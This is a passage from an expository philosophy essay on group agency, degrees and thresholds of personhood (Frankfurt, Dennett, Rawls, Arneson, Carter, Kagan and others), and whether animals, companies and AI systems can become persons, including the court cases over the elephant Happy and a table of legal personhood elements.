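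He tests the account on John and Jane, a couple who agree to paint their house together. If John hurts himself, Jane can carry on, so the pair isn't a group agent. If they start a painting business in which John finds customers and Jane paints, each job depends on the other and the business may qualify. A university qualifies more clearly, because teaching, research, enrolment and paying staff all support one another. Machines can be parts of a group agent too, since the account doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. A company's automated website and self-service tills may be as much a part of it as its cashiers.

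Unlike List and Pettit, Lewis-Martin counts the rescuers' human chain on the beach as a group agent, because people further out are in danger if someone in the middle lets go. He thinks it is arbitrary to require an agent to last longer than the rescue. But Pettit's objection about other situations would still apply if the rescue lasted a week. Two people carrying a heavy wardrobe would also seem to be a group agent on Lewis-Martin's account, since neither can continue without the other.

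Processes can sustain one another without forming an agent. Two countries in an arms race each build weapons because the other does, and the race would end if either stopped. Lewis-Martin can reply that being an individual is only one condition of agency, and that the pair of countries has no goal of its own. He says something similar about crystals, which might count as individuals but wouldn't be agents. This reply is fair, but it means his account needs a separate explanation of when a group has goals, which List and Pettit's procedures help to provide.

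Groups also vary in how much their parts depend on one another. Lewis-Martin expects a university to start deteriorating quickly if one of its main processes stops. That is likely if the university stops paying its staff, but teaching could probably continue for years without research.

### When many cells are one organism

Biologists face a similar question about when a collection of cells has become a single organism. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, proposes three measures, each of which comes in degrees:

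- *Bottleneck*: how far each new generation begins from something narrow, such as a single cell.
- *Germ line*: how far reproduction is the job of only some of the parts.
- *Integration*: how far the parts divide up the work, depend on one another and maintain a boundary with the outside.

A human body scores high on all three, because it grows from a fertilised egg, only its eggs or sperm produce children, and its organs can't live alone. A herd of buffalo scores low on all three. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* comes in between. Its amoebae live separately until they run out of food, when thousands of them gather into a slug that crawls away and grows into a stalk topped with spores. Roughly a fifth of the cells die forming the stalk, so there is some specialisation in reproduction, but the slug forms from many separate cells, so there is no bottleneck. An oak begins as a single cell, but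 branches all over the tree can produce acorns. The oak therefore scores higher on the bottleneck and the slime mould higher on reproductive specialisation, so neither ranks above the other overall.

Godfrey-Smith asks how far a collection of cells reproduces as a unit, because this affects how natural selection works on it. But an agent need not be able to reproduce; a mule is usually sterile, yet it is as much an agent as a horse. Companies rarely reproduce, so only integration is much use for comparing them with organisms. A company may divide up its work as finely as a body does, but its staff can leave for other jobs, whereas a liver cell can't. This makes the company less integrated than a body, though more integrated than a crowd.

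### General ability in groups

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people to see whether groups have a general factor of ability, as individuals do. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in their scores. In a second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the factor accounted for 44%.

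Members' average intelligence was only weakly related to this factor. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared the talking more equally. This suggested that groups have an ability that doesn't simply come from having clever members.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis's *Not as Smart as We Think* (2016) found no general factor in groups that communicated by computer. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta's *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) reported three studies with 312 people, which found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups and that taking turns to speak didn't help.

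In 2021, two teams combined the available studies. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skills did. The analysis used much more data than any single study, but some of the researchers had also worked on the original paper.

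In *g versus c*, Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester tested how well the factor predicts performance on further tasks. Across 857 groups, they found a correlation of 0.26, which means the factor accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. They judged that around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably, and advised against accepting the factor until independent teams had replicated it. Groups that do well on one task probably tend to do well on others, but it is uncertain how much of this comes from the group rather than its members.

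Even if the factor were well established, it wouldn't measure how much of an agent a group is. The experimenters brought people together, gave them their goals and sent them home afterwards. A group could solve every puzzle without having any aims of its own or any way of deciding what to do next. People who never meet can also be accurate collectively. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that when 787 visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, the middle guess was within 1% of the right answer. The visitors were no more a group agent than the crowd outside the shop. The company that runs the shop might be an agent even if it made slow and mediocre decisions for decades.

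Groups that discuss things well may also be better at noticing their own contradictions, but these studies didn't test that. Researchers could test it by giving established committees a series of connected questions over several months, replacing some members halfway through, and seeing which committees kept to their earlier decisions or openly revised them.

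## Personhood as a threshold, a scale or a series of levels

A company can make promises and answer for them. Pettit therefore calls it a personal agent, though he leaves its moral status open. Many philosophers think being a person takes more. Harry Frankfurt says a person has to care which of her desires move her. Daniel Dennett gives six conditions for personhood and doubts that anyone fully meets them.

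### Frankfurt's two addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette, which is a *first-order* desire, and also wish that she didn't want one, which is a *second-order* desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that leads to action. Not all second-order desires are volitions. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), mentions someone who would like to crave heroin just to know what the craving feels like, without wanting it to make him take any. Frankfurt thinks that nobody is a person without second-order volitions.

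Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he does so against his own will. Frankfurt calls the other addict a *wanton*. He may also have conflicting desires, such as wanting to spend the money on food, but he doesn't care which wins. Both men take the drug, so their behavior doesn't distinguish them.

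According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt doesn't treat rationality as the essential feature of persons because a wanton can also reason well. A wanton addict may work out an excellent plan for getting his next dose without ever asking whether he wants to be someone who plans for that. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons. Persons don't always have free will, as the unwilling addict shows, but only a person can lack the will she wants.

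*Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, objects that requiring second-order volitions for personhood seems a bit stipulative, since we would probably still call an adult without them a person. The wanton addict, who lacks them, could still hold a conversation, keep an appointment and complain about being cheated.

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines two stranger cases. In the first, deer in heat feel a passing revulsion against their usual desire to graze and will that desire to stop, without any reflection before or after. These deer have a second-order volition, but it would be absurd to give them the rights of persons and deny those rights to otherwise identical deer. In the second, aliens reason well about what is good and nearly always act on their conclusions. Their desires already agree with their judgment, so they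 never form desires about those desires. They seem to be persons, although they would count as wantons.

Frankfurt could reply that nobody can judge whether a desire is worth acting on without some second-order volition, so the aliens must have them. Arneson admits that this may be right. But the deer would still show that second-order volitions aren't enough. The reflection that usually lies behind them seems to be what matters, and people reflect on their desires to very different extents. The reason for valuing second-order volitions therefore makes personhood a matter of degree, even though Frankfurt's account at first makes it look all-or-nothing, since a being either has such volitions or doesn't.

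### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett discusses six conditions that philosophers have proposed for being a person, and he thinks each is correct on some interpretation:

1. *Rationality*: a person is a rational being.
2. *Mental states*: we can credit a person with beliefs, desires and the like.
3. *Stance*: whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude that others take towards it.
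4. *Reciprocity*: a person can take the same attitude towards others.
5. *Language*: a person can communicate in words.
6. *Self-consciousness*: a person is conscious in a special way, which includes being aware of her own actions and reasons.

The first three conditions go together, because taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as rational and crediting it with beliefs and desires. A chess program meets all three. A potted ivy just about meets them too, since we can predict that it will grow round a corner by supposing that it wants light. The three are necessary but not sufficient for reciprocity, which is necessary but not sufficient for language. Language is necessary for self-consciousness, and Dennett says in a note that he thinks it is also sufficient, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

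Reciprocity requires beliefs or desires about someone else's beliefs or desires. Dennett looks for evidence of it in deception. A correspondent told him about sitting in the only chair his own dog was allowed to sleep in. When whimpering failed, the dog went and scratched at the front door. He got up to let her out, and she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door, in which case she needed no beliefs about his mind. Trying something new, such as running to the window and growling, would have been better evidence.

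Language takes more than reciprocity. Dennett relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker who means something intends her hearer to respond in some way, to recognise that intention, and to respond because he recognises it. Suppose a girl breaks some china and her father leaves the pieces where his wife will find them. He wants his wife to believe that the girl broke it, but he isn't telling her so, because his plan works even if she never suspects that he had one. If he instead says to his wife "she broke it", he relies on his wife recognising what he is trying to do.

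Dennett puts self-consciousness last because people had been talking long before Grice described these intentions, and hardly anyone is aware of having them. But he argues, following Anscombe, that being responsible for an action does require awareness, because someone who doesn't know what she is doing can't give her reasons for it or be argued out of it. He explains second-order volitions in the same way. The unwilling addict has to treat himself as he would treat another person, by asking what he really wants and then trying arguments, threats or bribes.

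The conditions for personhood include differences of degree and differences of kind. A chess program is a much better example of a system with beliefs and desires than an ivy is, but that is a difference of degree. Having desires about someone else's desires is a difference of kind, because an ivy would never acquire such desires no matter how reliably it found the light.

### Why Dennett sets no passing grade

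Dennett thinks all six conditions are necessary for being a person in the moral sense, but he won't say they are jointly sufficient. He argues that the concept of a person sets a standard as well as describing abilities. A person's beliefs should be consistent and her statements sincere. Drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, Dennett adds that persons deal justly with one another, so creatures that don't are to that extent not persons. Human beings only approach this ideal. If being a person required meeting the conditions perfectly, there would be no persons, and Dennett sees no way to set a lower threshold that isn't arbitrary.

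Suppose a man knowingly and freely does something terrible. Dennett accepts that our grounds for blaming him are also grounds for doubting that he is a person we can blame, because they show how far he falls short of the ideal. He says that nothing could settle this doubt, and that when such problems arise we can't even be sure that we are persons ourselves.

This conclusion depends on treating bad conduct as evidence of missing abilities. A driver who goes through a red light usually knows how to stop at one. Similarly, a man who understood the arguments against his crime and ignored them had the ability that made it worth arguing with him, and we can blame him for not using it.

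Even if nobody fully meets the ideal of personhood, there could still be a sensible minimum. No wheel is perfectly round, but a wheel has to be round enough to roll, and we can say how round that is because we know what wheels are for. Setting a minimum for personhood would require a similar explanation of what the status is for.

### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls suggested how people with unequal abilities could have an equal status. He used the example of points inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (0, 0), a point $(x, y)$ is inside when

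$$x^2+y^2<1$$

A point is inside the unit circle if the squares of its coordinates add up to less than 1. The sum is 0.02 for (0.1, 0.1) and 0.90 for (0.9, 0.3), so both points are inside. The second is much nearer the edge, but it is no less inside than the first. The sum for (0.9, 0.5) is 1.06, so that point is outside. Rawls calls being inside the circle a *range property*, meaning that everything within a certain range has it equally, however much the underlying numbers vary.

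For Rawls, the range property that matters for justice is being a *moral person*. Andersson explains in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (2022) that this property rests on two abilities that come in degrees. One is the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life, and the other is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and act on principles of justice. Rawls doesn't say exactly how much of each someone needs, but he thinks the overwhelming majority of human beings have enough. Children count too, because they have the potential to develop these abilities.

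Suppose a single test could measure such abilities on a scale from 0 to 100, and three agents score 49, 51 and 90. The table shows each agent's status if personhood is a threshold at 50, a scale on which status equals the score, or a series of four levels with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75.

| Score | Threshold at 50 | Pure scale | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Not a person | 49 | Level 2 |
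| 51 | Person | 51 | Level 3 |
| 90 | Person | 90 | Level 4 |

If the threshold for personhood is a score of 50, an agent that scores 49 is not a person, while agents that score 51 and 90 both are, despite the much larger gap between them.

On a pure scale, every point counts the same. If an agent's interests count in proportion to its score, and there is only one painkiller, the agent with 51 has an equal claim to it when its headache is about 1.8 times as bad (90 ÷ 51) as that of the agent with 90. The agent with 49 needs a headache only about 1.04 times as bad as that of the agent with 51.

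With four levels, each agent is one level above the next, so a gap of two points has the same effect as a gap of 39. This depends on where the boundaries are. If they were at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the agents with 49 and 51 would share a level and the agent with 90 would be two levels above them.

The test might also be inaccurate. An error of three points would hardly matter on a pure scale, but under a threshold it could deny personhood to the agent with 51. Arneson points out that the threshold could be a range instead of a single point. For example, everything below 45 would definitely not be a person, everything above 55 definitely would be, and the status of anything in between would be indeterminate. That removes the sudden jump between 49 and 51, but agents with 56 and 90 would still be equals, and he finds this equality hardest to explain.

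### Arneson's objection

Arneson's problem comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people think human beings matter more than other animals because of their greater mental abilities, and that all human beings matter equally. But mental abilities vary among humans too, so if they rank people above dogs, they also seem to rank some people above others.

A threshold doesn't obviously justify treating everyone above it as equals. Arneson imagines a society that believes it is better to be tall and treats everyone over six feet as a first-class citizen. If height gives people their standing, it is hard to see why someone seven feet tall shouldn't rank above someone who only just qualifies. The same question arises about the sense of justice in Rawls's account, since some people are more committed to fairness than others, and some are better at working out what is fair. Rawls calls moral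 personality a range property, meaning that everyone who meets the minimum has it equally, but Arneson finds no plausible reason in Rawls's account for ignoring these differences.

A Kantian might look for an ability that doesn't come in degrees, such as setting oneself a goal. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that makes only three choices in its life, ten years apart, and each time chooses to have lunch now. It can set goals, but few people would call it a person. We value the ability to choose sensibly, at a reasonable pace, among complicated options, and some people have much more of this ability than others. Defenders of the transformative view of reason have the same difficulty, because a difference in kind between people and dogs wouldn't explain why better reasoners don't count for more.

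Arneson thinks that even if everyone can try to do what they think is right, this ability varies, because genes and upbringing make it easier for some people than for others. He adds that trying hard isn't always admirable, since a man whose conscience is always wrong is more likely to do the right thing if he is too weak to follow it.

Arneson imagines someone claiming that the most perceptive saints rank as far above the most unreflective villains as persons rank above beings just short of personhood. He asks what is wrong with this claim and admits that his search for an answer has been disappointing, but he doesn't conclude that people are unequal. He also thinks the problem gives some support to utilitarianism, because utilitarians can count equal interests equally without first deciding which beings are persons.

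### Carter on respect

In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) answers Arneson with an account of what it means to respect someone. He argues that once people have a certain minimum of the abilities that make them agents, respecting them involves not acting on any assessment of how far they exceed that minimum. He calls this *opacity respect* because it treats people as if we couldn't see inside them.

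Consent to medical treatment shows how a threshold might work. Before an operation, a surgeon may have to check that her patient can understand the risks and make a decision. If he can, his refusal is final. A brilliant logician's refusal has no more authority than that of a patient who had to ask her to explain everything twice.

Carter can therefore accept that the agent with 90 has greater abilities than the agent with 51. He denies only that their moral or political status should depend on the difference. He says that societies construct status and ought to base it on whether an agent is within the range.

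Opacity respect doesn't forbid all judgments of other people's abilities, which people make whenever an employer chooses between applicants or a chess player looks for an opponent of about her own strength. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes two versions of his view. In the "state only" version, the rule applies only to how the state treats its citizens. In the "twofold" version, individuals must also refrain from assessing one another's basic abilities as agents, and the state must ignore some less basic abilities as well. Both versions allow an employer to test how well someone types.

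Carter explains well how equal status can coexist with differences that everyone knows about. It is less clear that he justifies the threshold. People may reasonably find it humiliating when an official ranks them by how well they reason, which is a good reason not to rank them. But if the agent with 49 can understand that it has fallen short, it may feel just as humiliated. Arneson could also say that declining to look at how well people reason is how we treat those we already regard as equals, so it can't be what makes them equal.

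### A threshold with a purpose

Andersson defends Rawls differently, by narrowing the question. Rawls was asking how people who take part in a system of social cooperation should share its benefits and burdens. To take part, someone must be able to understand and follow common rules. A sense of justice provides this ability, and the threshold is the point at which someone can take part.

Driving licences work similarly. The test exists because traffic depends on drivers who can follow the rules, and a racing driver who passes it gets no greater right to use the road than anyone else. In the height example, by contrast, the society values tallness for its own sake and so has reason to value more of it. Andersson's explanation doesn't appeal to the value of having a sense of justice, so it gives no reason to think that people with a stronger sense of justice have a higher status.

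Andersson recognises that this doesn't yet prove that participants are equals. He adds that our abilities depend largely on genes and upbringing, which nobody deserves, so it seems wrong for ability to determine how much a person counts. An obvious objection is that luck also determines who reaches the threshold. Andersson answers that the need to take part explains why luck matters at the threshold, but nothing similar explains why it should matter above it. He admits that someone might still find a reason to give better participants a higher status.

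This is the most convincing of the replies to Arneson, but it covers only part of morality and doesn't settle whom we may kill or experiment on. Someone below the threshold may still have a claim on other grounds to help or compensation. The philosopher Christie Hartley argues that people with severe mental disabilities can cooperate without a developed sense of justice, for example by responding to their families and keeping them company. Andersson replies that family life is a different practice and may need its own principles. If so, there may be several thresholds for different purposes, and an agent could meet some but not others.

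### Kagan's graded view

Andersson lists Shelly Kagan among the philosophers who think differences above a threshold should count. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends on a being's psychological capacities. Animals count, but less than people, and some animals count less than others. A harm to a being with higher status matters more than an equal harm to a being with lower status.

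Kagan defends differences in status partly by appealing to fairness. Many people think we should give priority to those who are worst off. A mouse's life contains far less good than an ordinary human life, so if mice had the same status as people, we would apparently have to devote enormous resources to them. Kagan thinks this is absurd and that differences in status explain why. Arneson also finds priority for the worse off implausible when the choice is between a person and an animal that isn't a person, but plausible among people and among bonobos.

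A graded view implies in principle that the agent with 90 has a higher status than the agent with 51, but in practice Kagan recommends sorting beings into a few broad levels, based mostly on what is normal for a species. This is because we can't measure each individual's capacities accurately, and people have to be able to learn moral rules and apply them without lengthy calculation. Ordinary differences between people could easily fall within one level, since the scale also has to cover mice and insects.

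This treats people as equals for most purposes, but only as a useful approximation. A quick and accurate test of the relevant capacities would weaken Kagan's practical reason for treating the agents with 51 and 90 alike, though the rules would still have to be simple enough to follow. The test would not affect Carter's reason, because he objects to acting on the result however accurate it is. Arneson considers a practical defence of equality much like Kagan's and doubts that it captures what most people believe. We already know that people with advanced dementia reason less well than others, and we still want the law to protect them equally.

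### A status above persons

Suppose drugs, gene editing or brain implants gave someone a score of 900 on a longer version of the scale. On Rawls's view, she would be the equal of everyone else above 50. On a pure scale, she would count ten times as much as the agent with 90. With levels, she would count more than that agent only if there was another boundary between 90 and 900.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could create a moral status higher than personhood. He treats personhood as a threshold that depends on being able to give and respond to reasons. An enhanced person might do this far better than we do, but she would still be doing the same thing. Buchanan thinks it is hard to say what a higher status would be based on. We can name abilities that persons have and mice lack, but nobody has described one that would set some beings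 above persons in a comparable way.

Nicholas Agar (2013), in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?*, thinks we should expect to be unable to describe an ability that would give a being higher moral status than persons. A mouse can't understand what makes persons special, so beings above us might be special in a way that we can't understand. He argues by induction that there could well be a higher status, since some things have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. This is a short series to extrapolate from. The comparison with mice is also imperfect, because a mouse can't think about moral status at all, while people can discuss in general terms what might justify a higher one.

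Agar concludes that we should avoid creating such beings. Many people think it is permissible to kill mice in research that could save human lives. If there were beings as far above us as we are above mice, it might be permissible to sacrifice some of us for their benefit.

Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status*, agrees that Buchanan hasn't answered this worry but doesn't think it is a good objection to enhancement. He argues that ordinary people might lose some protection against being harmed for the sake of others, but the enhanced would have more protection than anyone has now, so protection needn't be worse distributed overall. That may be true, but it wouldn't help someone who couldn't afford the enhancement and had become easier to sacrifice.

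If status rose with ability, a higher status would be easy to explain, but people would already be unequal. Someone who wants all existing people to be equals but thinks an enhanced being could rank above them has to explain why a new level begins where it does. Andersson's approach suggests one possible explanation. The enhanced might develop a form of cooperation with rules too complex for the rest of us to follow, and only those who could take part would have a claim to a share of what it produced. That would give them a standing we lacked, but it would neither permit them to harm us nor weaken the claims we already have on one another.

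## Whether animals, companies and AI systems can become persons

Legal standing, upbringing and ability nearly always come together in human lives, which makes it hard to tell which of them makes someone a person. Once a newborn girl is registered, for example, she can own a house. Her parents talk to her long before she can answer, and over her first few years she acquires the abilities that philosophers associate with persons, such as giving reasons and keeping promises.

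Animals, companies and AI systems can have some of the abilities, upbringing and legal status of a person without having all three. An adult elephant can do far more than a newborn baby, but most courts treat the elephant as property. A company can own a house from the day it is registered, although nobody raised it. An AI system can discuss its reasons fluently, although it had no upbringing and is not legally a person.

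These cases also differ in how a candidate could become a person. It could *develop* into one by changing until it has whatever the status depends on. People could also *declare* it a person, which would change its status but not the candidate itself, just as the law makes someone an adult on her eighteenth birthday.

### Raising a child and raising an ape

A one-year-old and a dog have roughly similar abilities, but most people think the child has a higher moral status. One explanation is that the child has the potential to become a person, but the potential to gain a status doesn't usually give anyone that status early. For example, a medical student isn't allowed to perform surgery just because she could become a surgeon.

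Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum (2014) give a different explanation in *Person-Rearing Relationships as a Key to Higher Moral Status*. Adults bringing up a child aim to help her become a person in her own right. Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that this relationship changes both what the child is doing now and how valuable that activity is.

A beginner at the piano who hits five wrong notes and two right ones is playing a piece badly, while a cat that hits the same notes by walking along the keys isn't playing at all. Similarly, a baby who babbles back at her mother is having an incomplete conversation. If the ability to converse helps give persons their higher status, then the ability to converse incompletely has the same type of value and supports a higher status too.

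On this account, the higher status depends on being able to take part in such a relationship, so a baby has it even before anyone has looked after them. A dog doesn't have it, because even an owner who treats it like a baby and talks to it all day can't turn its barks into the beginnings of a conversation.

An ape raised by humans is a harder case. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and cuddled the two in the same way. At first Gua followed spoken requests better than Donald, but she never learned to talk, and Donald began to copy her food calls. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

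Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers in Georgia, got much further. He learned symbols on a keyboard while the researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues tested him on 660 spoken requests. He carried out 72% of them correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl called Alia.

Kanzi's upbringing and abilities at that point were a little like a child's. Whether he was on the way to becoming a person depends on which abilities he could have developed. He mostly used his symbols to ask for things, and decades of work with apes give little reason to think that more teaching would have led him to justify his actions or answer a complaint. If he could never have learned to do so, his upbringing was more like the dog's ride in the pram than like a child's. In that case, upbringing matters only for those who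 can develop the right abilities, so it isn't a route to personhood independent of capacities.

The same condition is hard to apply to some children. Parents may raise a severely disabled daughter with every hope for her, although she will never live independently. If their hope is enough to meet the condition, it is unclear why a devoted keeper's hope isn't enough for an ape. If their hope isn't enough, the account excludes some of the children whose status it ought to explain. Jaworska and Tannenbaum could reply that the parents' aim only has to be reasonable, and that doctors are often wrong about what a disabled child will learn. That reply covers many children, but not those whose future is certain.

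Even so, Kanzi's upbringing gave him abilities that wild bonobos don't have, and simply declaring him a person could not have done that. He developed partway towards personhood, even if he could never have become a person.

### An elephant at the mirror and in court

Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss (2006) studied three female elephants at the Bronx Zoo for *Self-Recognition in an Asian Elephant*. They put up a mirror about two and a half metres square and painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head, where she could see it only in the mirror. They painted a colourless mark on the other side to check whether the elephants were reacting to the smell or feel of the paint. One elephant, Happy, stood at the mirror and repeatedly touched the white cross with her trunk, but not the colourless mark. The other two, Maxine and Patty, didn't touch their crosses.

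One success is enough to show that an elephant can pass the mirror test. The two failures are harder to interpret, since many chimpanzees also fail, and an animal that often covers itself in mud may not care about a spot of paint. However, the test measures whether an animal recognises its own body. It can't measure awareness of one's own reasons, which is part of the self-consciousness that Dennett lists as a condition for personhood.

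The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, later applied for a writ of *habeas corpus* on Happy's behalf. Courts use this writ to make whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention. The group wanted the zoo to send Happy to a sanctuary. In June 2022, New York's highest court rejected the application by five votes to two.

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion. But she held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that legal rights come with duties, which animals can't bear. A ruling for Happy would also have cast doubt on keeping pets, farming animals and using service animals, and DiFiore thought the legislature should decide on such a change. The group was also asking the court to move Happy from one form of confinement to another, not to free her. The majority didn't think the legal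 personhood of companies helped Happy's case, because human beings act through companies, and companies have duties.

Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent. Wilson pointed out that courts had once used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. He concluded that courts could use it to ask whether a detention was unjust without first deciding that the prisoner was a person with full rights. Rivera objected that the majority's argument was circular, since it in effect denied Happy a right to liberty because she wasn't human. She thought that Happy's autonomy and the harm of captivity were what mattered.

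An obvious objection to the majority's point about duties is that babies have no duties either. The majority could answer that babies belong to a species whose members normally do, but this makes Happy's own abilities irrelevant. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency. *Legal personhood* is the status of being able to hold rights or duties. *Legal agency* is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by one's own actions, for example by signing a contract. A newborn baby has legal personhood but hardly any legal agency. Happy's inability to bear duties is therefore a good reason to deny her legal agency, but not legal personhood.

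In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar application for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The state's law lets a "person" seek habeas corpus, and the judges decided that an elephant isn't one. They added that their decision didn't depend on how highly they thought of elephants. In 2016, by contrast, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, declared a chimpanzee called Cecilia a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil.

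An elephant can therefore become a legal person by declaration. It is much less likely to develop into a being that makes claims on others and answers for what it does, and no experiment has come close to showing that elephants do this. But the moral case for moving Happy doesn't depend on her being a person in this sense. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a being can matter for its own sake only if it has, or could have, subjective experiences. Elephants almost certainly have them, and if captivity makes Happy suffer, that is a reason to move her.

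### Companies that perform as persons

List and Pettit think a company can be a person even though it is internally nothing like a human being. They reject the idea that personhood depends on what something is made of or contains, such as a soul. On their view, a person is an agent that can perform as a person under norms it shares with others. It can make claims, recognise the claims others have on it, and respond to them.

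Suppose a baker complains that the company running the village shop hasn't paid for last month's bread. The baker's claim is against the company, not the manager, and the company can check the invoice, dispute the total, or apologise and pay.

According to List and Pettit, it is fitting to hold an agent responsible if it faces choices between right and wrong, can judge those choices, and controls what it does. List illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Theorists call such a shortfall a *responsibility gap*.

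Blaming the company would have closed the responsibility gap, but List admits that this doesn't prove the company deserved the blame. When a hurricane does enormous damage and no person is responsible, nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. A company is a better candidate for responsibility because it can have an ethics committee, safety procedures and ways of acting on what they reveal. List would let powerful organisations operate only if they had such arrangements. Managers, owners and founders would still be responsible for their own parts in what went wrong.

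The philosopher Martin Kusch has criticised this theory. He argues that some of the medieval thinkers whom List and Pettit claim as predecessors, including Pope Innocent IV, regarded corporate persons as fictions. He also points out that List and Pettit don't explain why the ways companies resemble people should count for more than the ways they differ. He doubts that a neutral definition can settle who is a person, because people have always fought over the question, often for political reasons. He adds that List and Pettit don't make clear what it means to respect a company, given that its owners can sell it.

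The historical objection doesn't affect whether the theory is true. List and Pettit emphasise what a company can do because its abilities let it make and answer claims, not because they ignore how companies differ from people. The objection about respect is more serious. If a rival buys the shop's company and closes it, the villagers may have a grievance, but few people would think anyone had wronged the company itself.

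List's distinction between two sorts of rights explains this. A human being has *non-derivative* rights because she matters for her own sake. A university has only *derivative* rights. It can own buildings and employ staff because this helps it do work that benefits people, and lawmakers can take these rights away if they stop being useful. Companies also have only derivative rights, so selling one needn't be disrespectful.

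However, the distinction also means that calling a company a person settles very little about how to treat it, which was part of Kusch's complaint. In *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*, Gindis and Singer are content to separate corporate personhood from biology, metaphysics and morality. For them, the real problem is how to put human persons first without making companies less effective or harming democracy.

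### Recognition by others

Pettit's critic Townsend proposes that to be a person, a group must perform as one and others must also recognise it as one. He thinks this would help with the puzzle of how a collection of people could turn itself into an agent. He adopts an idea that the philosopher Robert Brandom finds in Hegel and illustrates with chess. Someone who wants to be a good chess player can choose which players' opinions to respect, but she can't make herself good by deciding that she is, because those players have to recognise her as one of them.

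In the same way, the villagers can jointly ask the bank and the baker to deal with their committee as a single party. If the bank and the baker do so, and the committee accepts their right to judge it, the committee has a status that its members couldn't have created by themselves.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition: love, which responds to someone's bodily and emotional needs, respect for her as a holder of rights, and esteem for her particular achievements. A company can receive respect when a court enforces its contract and esteem when customers admire its products. It has no bodily or emotional needs, so it can't receive love in Honneth's sense, even if people say they love a football club. A company might therefore be a person in only some respects, as might a small child, whose parents love her long before the law gives her all the rights of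 an adult.

Slaveholders refused to recognise the people they enslaved as persons, but those people were persons all the same. Recognition must therefore respond to something that is already there, at least in human beings. But before anyone deals with the committee as a party, there is much less about its personhood that the bank could get wrong. Recognition therefore seems to partly create the personhood of groups, but only to acknowledge that of human beings.

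A company can develop into an agent and can be declared a legal person, and either can happen without the other. The committee became an agent gradually, and it could have done so without registering. In an afternoon, a lawyer can register a shell company that has no staff or plans, which makes it a legal person but not yet an agent.

### What a legal declaration contains

Lawyers have long disagreed about what registering a company creates. *Ontology of Legal Personhood* (Banaś, 2025) groups the historical theories into aggregate theory, concessionism and realism. Roughly, aggregate theory treats a company as nothing more than its members, concessionism treats it as a creation of the state, and realism treats it as something real that the law acknowledges. New candidates for legal personhood challenge theories that began with companies. Aggregate theory, for example, is hard to apply to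 a river, because a river has no members.

In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki looks instead at what legal persons receive. Kurki thinks a common definition of a legal person, as anything that holds rights or duties, is too broad. Laws against cruelty arguably give a dog the right not to be beaten, but lawyers don't conclude that the dog is a legal person. Slave-holding societies imposed duties on enslaved people by punishing them for crimes, but denied that they were legal persons.

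Kurki therefore treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements. *Passive* elements, such as protection from harm and the ability to own property, don't require their holder to do anything. *Active* elements include making contracts and answering for crimes. Something can be a legal person without having the whole bundle. This table applies the idea to the law in most Western countries:

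| | Newborn baby | Adult | Company | Zoo elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life and liberty | Yes | Yes | Very little | Mainly against cruelty |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freedom from being owned | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bringing a claim in court | Through a guardian | Yes | Through its officers | Rarely |
| Making contracts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
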